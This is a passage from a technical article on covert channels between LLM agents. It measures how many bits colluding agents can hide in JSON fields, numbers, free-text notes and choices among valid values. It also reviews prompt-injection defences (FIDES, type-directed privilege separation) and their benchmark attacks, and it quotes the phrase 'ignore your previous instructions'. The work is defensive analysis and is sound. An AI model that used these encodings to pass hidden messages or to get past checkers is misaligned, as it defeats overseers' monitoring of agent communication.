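ASN.1, a notation for structured data from the 1980s, handles this case better because it has separate types for ordered and unordered collections. Its Distinguished Encoding Rules (DER), which digital certificates use, allow exactly one encoding of each value and sort the unordered collections. The more permissive Basic Encoding Rules let a writer represent "true" by any of the 255 nonzero bytes, so the choice of byte can hide almost 8 bits, whereas DER permits only one of those bytes.

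JCS also doesn't change the contents of strings. If a field holds a whole number as text, "055" and "55" remain different, as do the same time written with "10" and "10.000" seconds. So do the two forms of é, lookalike letters, and texts with and without invisible characters. Rundgren and colleagues require every program in the chain to preserve strings exactly, because any change would break the signature. A checker that normalises Unicode must therefore do so before anyone signs the message, or sign the rewritten message itself.

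Unicode normalisation merges the two forms of é but not a Latin o and a Cyrillic one, which are different letters that look alike, so the checker needs a separate list of lookalikes. JCS also doesn't merge a missing note field with an empty one, or two names for the same tool, even though they mean the same thing. The simplest fix for both is a schema that requires every field and lists only one name for each value.

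### Why text hides the choice of tokens

The number of ways to divide a text into tokens grows quickly with its length. A string of n characters has n − 1 places where one token could end and the next begin, so it has at most 2^(n−1) divisions. "done" can be divided in 8 ways, enough to encode 3 bits, if the vocabulary contains every piece. Real vocabularies contain only some of the pieces, but a whole message can still have many possible divisions.

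A receiver that gets only text can't see how the sender split that text into tokens, because the software joins the tokens into characters before sending them and the receiving model splits the text again with its own tokeniser. Converting to text is therefore a form of canonicalisation, and it discards nothing the receiver was supposed to get.

This works only if the receiver gets nothing else that depends on the tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic can both stream a structured message while the model is still writing it, and the pieces may reveal where tokens end. A token count, which providers record for billing, would also show whether the model wrote "done" as one token or two. The checker should therefore wait for the complete message and forward only the text.

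### A benchmark of canonicalisation

In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) tested how well canonicalisation works on the text that agents send out. He works at Enclawed, which makes the system he tested, and he also devised the benchmark's hiding schemes.

The system passes outgoing text through up to ten stages, each of which can forward, rewrite, delay or block it. The first stage, the canonicaliser, strips invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters and sorts JSON fields. By default, only this stage and a filter for passwords and similar secrets act on the text, while most of the others just log what they find.

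For each hiding place, Metere built an encoder that hides random bits in a harmless message, and a decoder that knows the scheme and tries to recover the bits from whatever gets through. He ran 20 trials for each scheme in each setting and measured how much information the recovered bits gave about the hidden ones. (A later section covers the estimator.)

Sorting the fields reduced the measured capacity of JSON field order to zero in both settings. Measured capacity also fell to zero in both settings for lookalike letters and invisible characters, and the decoders did no better than guessing. When information was hidden in the number of spaces between words, the default setting flagged the messages in every trial but removed none of the hidden information. The measured capacity fell to zero only when every stage was enforcing.

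The whitespace result doesn't fit Metere's description, which says the canonicaliser normalises whitespace. In practice, a later stage that only logs by default seems to handle it. Collapsing spaces in ordinary text can ruin a block of code or a table, so caution is reasonable there. But spaces between the symbols of a JSON object don't affect its content, so a checker can always remove them.

For field order, the counting argument is stronger evidence than the benchmark. A correct sorting program gives the same output for all 720 orders, so field order cannot carry a hidden message past it, and the trials mainly confirm that this program sorts correctly. No similar argument covers lookalike and invisible characters, so the benchmark result for them holds only for the characters the encoders used. Metere calls removing these characters lossless, which is reasonable for English, but Persian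 spelling uses an invisible character, and replacing Cyrillic letters would damage a note in Russian.

The system also checks only the text of a message. Metere notes that interactive elements and message metadata don't pass through this check, so they need their own checkers.

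## How much can a number still carry?

A sender filling in the confidence field of the task report chooses which number to send and how to write it. Canonical writing completely removes the choice of how to write the number, but the sender still chooses the value, which usually gives it far more options.

### One value, many spellings

In JSON, 0.5, 0.50, 5e-1 and 5E-1 all represent the same value (the last two mean 5 × 10⁻¹). Choosing among these four spellings of at most four characters can carry 2 bits. Longer spellings can carry more, because JSON sets no limit on trailing zeros. A schema doesn't prevent this, because JSON Schema accepts exponential notation wherever it accepts a number.

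RFC 8785, the canonicalisation standard from the previous section, gives each value one spelling. It treats every number as a double, the 64-bit format that most programming languages use for decimals. The checker converts the number to the nearest double and writes the shortest decimal that converts back to the same double. Rundgren and colleagues give examples in which 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Exponents remain only for very large and very small numbers, and minus zero becomes 0.

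Two candidates can be equally short, so programs also have to agree on which one to write. *Shortest Round-Trip*, a programmer's account of implementing the standard in Go, calls number formatting the hardest part. A formatting mistake can break a digital signature, but it matters much less for a hidden channel, because a checker that always spells a given double the same way leaves the sender no choice, even if that spelling is wrong.

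### Where doubles cause trouble

A double can represent every whole number only up to 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion. Beyond that, some neighbouring whole numbers round to the same value. A checker that follows the standard turns 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992, which removes a little room for hidden data but could also send a payment to the wrong account. Rundgren and colleagues recommend keeping true integers between −9007199254740991 and 9007199254740991.

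Most decimals can't be stored exactly as double-precision numbers, which is why many programs give 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. Honest agents that pass on calculated values will therefore sometimes send strange final digits, so an auditor can't treat such digits as evidence of a hidden message.

Rundgren and colleagues require strings instead of JSON numbers for amounts of money and very large integers. Strings avoid rounding, but the same amount can still be written in more than one way, such as "26000.33" and "26000.330". Sending the amount in cents, as the integer 2600033, avoids both problems.

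### The low-order digits

Once the checker has fixed the spelling, 0.85 and 0.850 are the same message, but 0.85 and 0.8500000000000001 are not. The table counts the values that the confidence field can take under different rules, with log2 of each count:

| Rule for the field | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any double | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64.0 |
| any double from 0 to 1 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 62.0 |
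| 0 to 1, three decimals | 1,001 | 9.97 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 101 | 6.66 |
| 0 to 1, one decimal | 11 | 3.46 |
| 0 to 1, in quarters | 5 | 2.32 |

Limiting a double to the range 0 to 1 removes only about 2 of its 64 bits, because half of all doubles are negative and about half of the positive ones lie between 0 and 1. Limiting the number of decimals removes far more. A sender could pass a 128-bit encryption key in three reports if the field accepts any double from 0 to 1, but would need 20 reports if it accepts only two decimals.

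A sender can hide data in a confidence score while misstating its confidence only slightly. About 9 × 10¹⁴ doubles lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so a sender whose true confidence is 0.85 can hide almost 50 bits and still be right to within 0.05. Metere lists the equivalent for images, where a sender hides data in the lowest bit of each pixel. If the score is limited to two decimals, the same sender can choose among ten values from 0.80 to 0.89, which can carry 3.32 bits. A defender should still count all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00, because nobody else knows the agent's true confidence and a deliberate sender may be willing to report a false one.

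An integer field without limits can hide more data than a double. JSON allows any number of digits, and each digit adds log2 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a hundred digits can carry about 332 bits. A checker that converts the integer to a double cuts this to at most 64 bits, and limiting the integer to the range that Rundgren and colleagues recommend cuts it to 54.

### Ranges, steps and rounding

A designer can limit the values with a range and a fixed step. For a range from a to b in steps of s, where s divides the range evenly, the number of values is

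N = (b − a) / s + 1

and the field can carry at most log2 N bits. Making the step ten times coarser removes about 3.3 bits.

In JSON Schema, `minimum` and `maximum` set a number's range, and `multipleOf` sets its step. Software often mishandles a step of 0.01. In double arithmetic, 0.3 divided by 0.1 is 2.9999999999999996, so a naive check finds that 0.3 is not a multiple of 0.1. JSON Schema defines precision independently of doubles, so 0.3 is valid under the standard. *Known limitations*, a set of notes for developers who use Google's Gemini models, warns that a step of 0.01 causes validation failures and suggests removing it or checking the value afterwards. A defender can test a checker with cases from a test file in the Go project's repositories, in which 0.0075 is a multiple of 0.0001 and 0.00751 is not.

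Integer scores avoid the problem. The agent reports its confidence as a whole percentage:

```json
"confidence": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100 }
```

This field has the same 101 values as the two-decimal version, and programs can check it exactly.

The trusted checker can also round the numbers it receives. Rounding has two advantages over rejection. An honest agent that writes 0.8512 still gets its report through, and the sender can't use rejections as a signal. The checker needs a fixed rule for halfway cases, such as whether 0.85 becomes 0.8 or 0.9 when rounded to one decimal place.

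The capacity falls to zero if the sender doesn't supply the number. If "confidence" meant the share of automated tests that the work passed, the checker could run the tests itself and write 0.85 for 17 passes out of 20. Lampson proposed the same solution for the bill. It fails if the sender can influence the calculation, for example by choosing which tests to run, and it doesn't work for a judgement that only the model can make.

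### Do engines enforce numeric limits?

An engine has to translate a numeric limit into patterns of digits to enforce it. For example, a whole number from 0 to 100 is either a single digit, a nonzero digit followed by any digit, or "100". If the number must be a multiple of 5, its last digit must be 0 or 5. For multiples of other whole numbers, the parser can track the remainder as it reads each digit.

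Grammars can enforce simple bounds on numbers. For example, llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* demonstrates its grammar converter on a schema that limits an age to whole numbers from 0 to 150. According to Guidance's documentation, such bounds "cannot really be supported" when a language model generates text, which is too pessimistic for simple cases like this one.

Tests suggest that support for numeric limits is patchy, though. dottxt's *JSON Schema Structured Generation Comparison* (2026) tested XGrammar 0.1.29 on small cases. The engine accepted 11 where the schema required a multiple of 5, and 5.29 where the minimum was 5.3. It also accepted 5 when a schema set two overlapping ranges for the same integer and the lower maximum was 4. In an integer field with a minimum of −13, it blocked −12, a valid value that an honest agent might need. dottxt's own engine, dotjson, passed the range tests but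 did not compile a schema with a step of 2.2, because it supports only whole-number steps.

dottxt sells a competing product, so it has an interest in these results. But each case consists of one schema and one input, which makes it easy to repeat on a newer version. The failure on steps costs the defender more than the one on the minimum. A score from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 has 21 values and can carry 4.39 bits, but if the engine ignores the step, the field can carry 6.66.

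The commercial services also differ. The table follows OpenAI's developer guide, Anthropic's guide and Google Cloud's *Structured output*:

| Service | `minimum`, `maximum` | `multipleOf` | If the schema uses an unsupported keyword |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | yes, except on fine-tuned models | yes, except on fine-tuned models | returns an error |
| Anthropic | no | no | returns an error |
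| Google Cloud | yes | no | ignores the keyword |

Amazon's Bedrock service supports none of the three keywords, according to AWS's *Structured output*.

Google Cloud's behaviour is the riskiest for a defender, because it accepts a schema with a step of 0.1 without an error but still lets the model write any number of decimals. Anthropic's error message protects only developers who send the schema directly. Most of Anthropic's software libraries remove the unsupported limits, add them to the field's description as text, and send the simplified schema. Some then validate the reply against the original schema, but they do so on the caller's computer. If the caller also runs the sending agent, the trusted checker has to repeat the validation.

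Listing the allowed values avoids most of these differences. Google Cloud accepts only strings in enumerated fields, so a list of eleven strings from "0.0" to "1.0" is the most portable choice, and it also fixes how each number is written. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enumerated values per schema, enough for all 101 values at two decimals.

### Timestamps, identifiers and hashes

Some strings encode large numbers. A timestamp with milliseconds has 3.6 million possible values within an hour, so it can carry almost 22 bits even if the receiver rejects any time outside that hour. A random identifier in the common UUID format has 122 freely chosen bits, and a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, has 256. One such field can carry more than all the other fields of the task report combined, excluding the note.

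OpenAI and Anthropic both let a schema require the `date-time` or `uuid` format. A mask can then enforce that format, but it can't ensure that the time is correct or the identifier is random. Inspecting the identifiers afterwards doesn't help much either, since well-encrypted data looks just like random data.

Timestamps are the easiest numbers to take away from the sender. A language model has no clock and can only copy a time from its input or make one up, so the checker can write the time instead without losing information. But the sender may still choose when to send the message, and a timestamp with milliseconds would give the receiver a precise record of that choice. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that confines agents, collects outgoing requests and releases them in fixed time windows. A checker that does the same can record only the window. If the message must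 report when something else happened, such as a change to a file, the checker can take that time from the system's log.

The checker should also generate identifiers, for example by numbering messages in the order they arrive. If an identifier refers to something that already exists, the sender should choose it from a list that the checker controls. The `evidence_id` field works this way, so with 16 records it can carry at most 4 bits, compared with 122 bits if the agent could invent a UUID for each record.

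When a message includes a file's hash, the checker can compute the hash itself and either insert it or compare it with the sender's. Only one value is then correct for a given file. A sender that can edit the file can still influence the hash, because even one extra space changes it. The checker should therefore canonicalise the file before hashing it, where the format allows, or replace the hash with an identifier of its own.

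### How fine should the step be?

The step between allowed values should be no finer than the receiver needs for its decision. Suppose an undetected error in a report costs $1,000 and a manual check costs $20. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2%, which means a confidence below 0.98. If agents report confidence to two decimals, the receiver checks a report at 0.96, where the expected loss is $40, and accepts one at 0.99, where it is $10.

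Rounded to one decimal place, both numbers become 1.0. If the receiver treats them as exactly 1.0 and skips both checks, each report at 0.96 costs $20 more on average than checking it would have.

Two decimals would prevent this loss, but the field could carry 6.66 bits. The receiver only has to decide whether to check, so the field needs two values, "below 0.98" and "0.98 or higher". It can then carry 1 bit. In general, a decision with k cut-off points needs k + 1 bands, which can carry at most log2(k + 1) bits. The bands have to include the cut-offs of every receiver that uses the field, and someone has to update them when the costs change.

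## What do free-text fields let through, and what can replace them?

The note in the task report accepts any text of up to 40 characters. If the schema restricts it to the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard, each character can carry log2 95 ≈ 6.57 bits. Counting the shorter notes as well, the field can carry up to

log2(95⁰ + 95¹ + … + 95⁴⁰) ≈ 262.8 bits

The other five fields together can carry about 17.2 bits if the confidence has two decimals. The note can carry about 15 times as much, enough for two 128-bit encryption keys. Tightening the other fields hardly matters as long as the note stays. Rounding the confidence to one decimal, for example, only cuts the total from about 280 bits to 277. If the schema limits the note's length but not its characters, 40 characters can carry roughly 800 bits, because Unicode has about 1.1 million possible characters.

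### How much ordinary text carries

Ordinary text uses only a small part of this capacity. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, measured how much three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters vary their answers to the same prompt. For each of four tasks, they generated 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. They report the effective number of choices per token, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the entropy in bits. For the versions trained to follow instructions, the entropy ranges from 0.06 bits per token when Gemma writes code to 1.55 when Llama writes stories.

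*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that a token of English text averages four to five characters. A 40-character note is therefore about eight to ten tokens, and at these rates its entropy would be between half a bit and 16 bits. This is a rough estimate, because none of the four tasks involved short notes, and the first words of a text may be harder to predict than later ones. The figure is similar for text written by people. Scheibner and colleagues estimate the entropy of some kinds of English at less than half a bit per character when a model has thousands of preceding characters as context, or less than 20 bits for 40 characters.

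A validator accepts forty random characters as well as a sentence, so only monitoring that compares a sender's notes with honest notes can hold someone deliberately hiding information to the lower figure. Even with that monitoring, the upper end of the estimate almost equals the total for all the other fields.

### Limits on length, characters and words

A free-text field with an alphabet of k characters and a maximum length of L can carry slightly more than L log2 k bits. Shortening the field usually reduces this capacity more than banning characters does, because halving the length halves the capacity, while halving the alphabet removes only one bit per character.

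| Rule for the note | Capacity in bits |
| --- | --- |
| up to 40 printable characters | 262.8 |
| up to 40 lowercase letters, digits and spaces | 208.4 |
| up to 20 printable characters | 131.4 |
| up to five words from a list of 1,000 | 49.8 |
| three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits | 27.4 |
| one of 12 listed reasons | 3.6 |

The five-word rule assumes exactly one space between words. A pattern such as `[A-Z]{3}-[0-9]{4}` helps because it fixes the length and restricts each position separately, but it applies to the whole string only if it begins with `^` and ends with `$`. Designers often leave these out. JSON Schema accepts a string if the pattern matches any part of it, so without them the pattern also accepts a long text that contains "ABC-1234".

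A restricted vocabulary keeps the note readable, but the sender can still choose words for their position in the list of allowed words instead of their meaning. For example, "Slow blue agent under Tuesday" would be a valid note.

### Reasons, templates and references

Most free-text notes probably convey one of a few messages. A designer can collect notes from honest agents, group them by what the receiver does with them, and make each group a value in an enumerated field. The field can also include the value "other" for anything that doesn't fit, with the explanation going to a log that people can read but the receiving agent can't.

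A field with only two allowed values can sometimes replace free text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a privacy filter in which a separate model compares an agent's proposed output with the protected records. That model returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal something about the records. Each answer can carry at most 1 bit, but the total grows if an agent can submit many outputs.

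Where a list of fixed reasons is too crude, a template can combine several small choices. The note "one image loads slowly" could become:

```json
"note": {
  "template": "defect",
  "count": 1,
  "item": "image",
  "problem": "loads_slowly"
}
```

If the count runs from 1 to 10 and the designer lists eight items and six problems, this template allows 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 different notes. A second template, "waiting for" one of eight agents, adds 8 more, and "nothing to add" brings the total to 489, or 8.9 bits. Slots multiply the number of possible notes, while extra templates only add to it. If the receiver needs a sentence, the checker can write one from the slots, so the sender has no influence on the wording.

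A message can also refer to stored text, as `evidence_id` does. Longer records don't increase how much the sender can convey by choosing one. This limit holds only if the sender can't write the records, because otherwise it can put free text in a record that the receiver opens. Test results and system logs are safer, although a sender may still influence what they contain.

### Opaque variables

Sometimes an agent has to pass on text that it doesn't need to read. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern for this in 2023. Software stores the text in a variable, and the agent sees only the variable's name. To send three emails to a user, for instance, the agent asks for a message with the content `#read_emails_0`, and the software inserts the emails just before sending.

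The agent can't read the text in such an opaque variable, but whoever finally reads the text still gets all of it. An opaque variable therefore protects a router agent that forwards a note to a person, but it doesn't help if the note's final reader is an agent colluding with the sender.

Hiding the text may also leave its structure visible. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The software hides the channel names and the messages, but the agent can see how many hidden messages each channel returns, so it finds that the fourth channel is empty and adds Alice to it. The agent needed the count for this task, but a sender that controls the length of a list can use that length to encode a number. A list of 0 to 15 hidden items can carry 4 bits.

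### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft use opaque variables in FIDES, a system they built to stop prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, and a model that reads the instructions follows them.

In FIDES, every piece of data carries a security label that records whether the data comes from a trusted source (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality). Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dora the other, only Bob and Carl may read the summary.

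The planner is the part of the agent that asks a language model what to do next. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable, so the context keeps its label. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The policy might allow a bank transfer only if the planner's context contains no untrusted data, or an email only if every recipient may read its contents.

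A planner that can't see any untrusted data can't do tasks that depend on it. For these tasks, Costa and colleagues add a data type to the label and arrange the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

The symbol ⊑ means that the type on the left is at most as permissive as the type on the right. A Boolean (a yes-or-no value) or an enumerated value can carry only a limited amount of information, while a string can carry any amount unless the schema sets a limit. The full label is a pair such as ((untrusted, public), bool), so a policy can allow an untrusted Boolean to influence an important action but block an untrusted string from doing so.

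The planner gets such values through constrained queries. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner reads the emails, which FIDES hides in a variable.
2. It asks an isolated model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. Constrained decoding forces the answer to be a Boolean.
3. It opens the variable that holds the answer and learns one bit.
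4. If the answer is yes, it has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It passes that variable, unread, to the calendar tool.

An email could still contain malicious instructions, and the isolated model might follow them, but it could only give the planner a wrong yes or no. (It could also put false details into the calendar event, unless the policy requires trusted arguments as well.)

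The type order ranks single values but doesn't add up bits across queries. Combining two bool labels gives another bool label, even though the two answers can carry 2 bits. A planner that asked 263 yes-or-no questions could reconstruct any 40-character note, and the note's label would still be bool. The planner also supplies the output schema for each query, which is reasonable if the planner is honest, as Costa and colleagues assume. To limit what two colluding agents can exchange, someone else would have to fix the schemas in advance and count the queries.

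### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. They marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did both the planning and the isolated queries in the main tests. Each figure is an average over five runs.

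Policy checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero against a basic planner and from 21 to zero against FIDES. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and found, for example, tool calls that the policy had blocked before they ran. They also excluded attacks that only change what the agent writes to the user, such as making it praise a particular destination.

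The security reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed. The table gives this share, in percent, when nobody was attacking:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, GPT-4o, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| FIDES, o1, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

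With checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the isolated model when it should have. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but some tasks will fail with any model. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

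These results provide little evidence about the type order, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested, having found it unnecessary for most of the tasks. But they classify more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as requiring the planner to look at data before deciding what to do, and they designed Boolean and enumerated answers for such tasks.

The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in which order, may learn something about the hidden data. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave out these indirect flows, because blocking them would essentially stop an agent that had read anything secret from calling any tool with publicly visible effects.

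Microsoft has released FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Other work tries to recover the lost tasks. For instance, when a call is blocked, *APPA* (2026) searches for a route that the policy permits.

### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, developed the idea of typed answers further and tested it. Their design has two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted data and can't take any actions, while a privileged agent acts but never reads the data. The quarantined agent may send the privileged one only four types of value:

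| Type | Permitted values |
| --- | --- |
| int | whole numbers |
| float | decimal numbers |
| bool | true or false |
| enum | one of a fixed list of strings that the designer has vetted |

The designer can combine these into a larger message, called a handoff, and constrained decoding enforces its schema. Handoffs may contain arrays (lists of values), but only up to a small maximum length, because a long array of numbers could encode text that the privileged agent might decode and obey. The quarantined agent can also fill opaque variables. The privileged agent may send the quarantined agent anything, including free text.

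Jacob and colleagues compared a defended and an undefended agent in three case studies:

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

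The shopping agent looked for products that matched 500 customer requests in a simulated shop. In the attack, a review of the right product claimed it was illegal and told the agent to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined agent replaced each review with two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. Together, the two scores can carry 6.9 bits. The privileged agent used only the medians and the number of reviews. If a trusted checker calculated the medians instead, the individual scores would never reach the receiver, and more reviews would barely increase the capacity.

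The calendar agent negotiated meeting times by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker replied to its emails by asking for the user's whole calendar. In the defended version, the quarantined agent turned the emails into a list of time slots, and the meeting's description was passed in an opaque variable. The week had 63 one-hour slots. If the list may contain any of them, it can carry 63 bits, because each slot is either in or out. If the list may contain at most three slots, and the checker sorts them and removes duplicates, it can carry 15.3 bits.

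Bug fixing needed a much more detailed handoff. The agents worked on 180 real bug reports from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The attack was a line at the end of each report asking for an extra file. The quarantined agent classified the bug as one of 52 types, estimated the scope of the repair on a three-value scale, and listed suspicious regions of the code. For each region, it gave the file number, the first and last line, and one of eight roles. A planning agent that saw only this handoff wrote three repair plans, and a judge that had read the original report chose among them by returning a number.

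Even so, the success rate fell by 23 points, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. (What agents can no longer tell each other without free text is the subject of a later section.)

### Blocking instructions and limiting bits

Both systems are designed to keep a model from reading an attacker's instructions. Jacob and colleagues permit integers of any size because a number can't contain a command. That is a sensible defense against injected text, but it doesn't limit how much a model can hide in an integer. Any 40-character note can be written as an integer of at most 80 digits, and a receiver that knows the code can decode it.

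The two goals can diverge widely in the bug-fixing handoff, which has no room for an English sentence but could pass on an encryption key. Suppose the code has 2,000 files of 500 lines each, and the handoff may list five regions. For each region, the file number can carry 11 bits, a valid pair of first and last lines 16.9, and the role 3. With the bug type and the scope, the whole handoff can carry about 162 bits.

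A field that can carry only 1 bit can still deliver an instruction, for example if its two allowed values are "proceed" and "ignore your previous instructions". This is why Jacob and colleagues require the designer to vet every string in a list.

The two systems also make different assumptions about who is hostile. An attacker who plants text in an email wants to control a planner that isn't cooperating. Two colluding agents already share an aim and perhaps a code, and the receiver will look for patterns that an honest planner would ignore. Limiting what they can hide requires a range for every integer, a maximum length for every array, and a count of the handoffs. Messages from the privileged agent to the quarantined one need the same limits, since free text would leave that direction unrestricted.

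A designer can often reduce how many bits a message can carry by asking for a less detailed answer. If the bug-fixing agent named a function instead of a range of lines, and each file had 20 functions, a region could carry 18.3 bits instead of 30.9. Five regions and the two other fields could then carry about 99 bits instead of 162. The agent might become less accurate, and a designer would have to test by how much.

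## What can an agent signal by choosing among valid values?

Suppose a designer has tightened the task report as far as the format allows. The note is gone, the checker fills in the status, confidence and evidence record from test results and system logs, and every message has one canonical form. The sender still decides which agent should take the next step and how urgent that step is. If all eight agents are equally suitable and nothing about the task settles its urgency, the sender can choose among 8 × 3 = 24 reports, all of them valid and useful. That choice can carry

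log2 24 = log2 8 + log2 3 ≈ 4.58 bits

At this rate, a sender could pass a 128-bit encryption key in 28 reports. A grammar can't remove these bits without removing values that the receiver needs. Some tasks should go to agent_3 and some are urgent, so the format has to permit both values.

### Counting the valid alternatives

The valid alternatives are the messages that satisfy the schema and serve the task acceptably, and there are usually fewer of them than the format permits. For example, the format permits eight names for the assignee, which is 3 bits. Suppose 60% of tasks have only one suitable agent, 30% have two and 10% have four. The choice of assignee can then carry 0, 1 or 2 bits, depending on the task, for an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 bits per report.

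An overseer who can check which agents are suitable can limit the sender to the lower figure. Otherwise, the sender can name any of the eight agents and pass 3 bits, but some tasks will go to the wrong agent.

A designer should count whole messages, because the fields may depend on each other. For example, if only agent_1 and agent_2 accept high-priority work, 2 valid reports have high priority and 16 have low or medium priority. The total is 18 instead of 24, so the capacity falls to 4.17 bits.

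Plans leave an agent the same kind of freedom. Four steps that can run in any order can be arranged in 4! = 24 ways, so the choice of order can also carry 4.58 bits. If one step must come before another, 12 orders remain and the capacity falls to 3.58 bits. A checker can sort a plan's steps only if it is given their dependencies.

The choice can reveal information even if the agents have no agreement. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examines the web requests of four agents, including OpenAI's Codex. Where an agent goes next depends on both what it has read and what it privately knows about its task, so someone who watches its requests can learn about that private knowledge. The study counts a choice among k web addresses as log2 k bits, the same as a choice among k assignees.

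### Tailor's argument

Tailor turns this count into a general statement about colluding agents. Let N be the number of valid alternatives for one message, and suppose the agents have N equally likely hidden values, one for each alternative. If the receiver almost never misreads the choice, the leak is about log2 N bits. (Tailor calls the number M, which in the formulas below stands for the message.) He doesn't prove this, but the proof is short. By the definition of mutual information,

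I(S; M | A) = H(S | A) − H(S | M, A)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the hidden value, which is log2 N because all N values are equally likely. The second is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about that value, which is zero if the receiver never misreads the choice.

Tailor presents log2 N as a lower bound on the leak. It is also the upper limit, as the earlier bound on I(S; M | A) showed. The leak is therefore exactly log2 N when the receiver makes no errors, and slightly less when it makes a few. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts the remaining uncertainty at no more than

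h(e) + e log2(N − 1)

where e is the error rate and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With 24 alternatives and one error in a hundred, this comes to about 0.13 bits, so the report still passes at least 4.46 of its 4.58 bits.

Tailor concludes that a narrower syntax can't close this channel while the sender remains free to choose among alternatives. A public tie-break rule that picks one of them would remove that choice, and the next section examines such rules. He also disputes the intuition that predictable output is safe. A task with only one acceptable answer leaves the sender nothing to choose, but he thinks real systems rarely stay that constrained for many messages.

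### Tailor's baseline tests

Tailor also ran experiments, and one of their results seems to contradict the argument. A guesser trained on the agents' messages tried to recover their hidden value. Its recovery advantage is the share of values it got right, minus the share that the best blind guess would get right. Tailor compared six ways of handling messages:

| Handling | Recovery advantage | Utility | Exact success |
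| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw messages | 0.315 | 0.705 | 0.625 |
| Audit only | 0.315 | 0.705 | 0.625 |
| Paraphrase | 0.241 | 0.704 | 0.597 |
| Sanitise | 0.181 | 0.800 | 0.748 |
| Overseer | 0.000 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| Schema only | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.833 |

The guesser beat the blind guess by 31.5 percentage points with raw messages but did no better than the blind guess with schema-only messages. The raw and audit-only rows are identical, as expected if auditing only records messages without blocking them.

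The schema also appears to have made the agents more useful. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because Tailor's utility score combines task completion with correct formatting and policy compliance, and a schema improves formatting almost by definition. But exact success, which should depend less on formatting, also rose, from 0.625 to 0.833.

This is thin evidence for a general claim. The work is a preprint by a single author, Tailor. The models he names, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are small open models from 2024. More capable models might use valid choices in ways that these did not. Tailor also doesn't report how many valid alternatives the schema allowed, so the zero can't be compared with a log2 N for the same messages.

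### The spread between kinds of task

A separate table in the paper breaks results down by kind of task, averaged over runs with seven random seeds:

| Kind of task | Recovery advantage | Utility | Exact success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarisation | 0.024 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Multi-agent decision | 0.036 | 0.920 | 0.982 |
| Tool use | 0.131 | 0.697 | 0.601 |
| "TEPS" (not spelled out) | 0.256 | 0.854 | 0.842 |
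| Planning | 0.345 | 0.721 | 0.670 |
| Negotiation | 0.345 | 0.918 | 0.842 |

If the hidden value were a fair coin flip, the guesser would be right 84.5% of the time in planning and negotiation (an advantage of 0.345), but only 52.4% of the time in summarisation.

Recovery varied greatly between tasks in this table, but Tailor does not name the controls in force. He says only that the results come from his tests with open models. The table can't be a breakdown of the schema-only result, because every kind of task has an advantage above zero, so no average of these figures can give 0.000. It therefore doesn't show how much an agent can signal in planning or negotiation when a schema is the only control.

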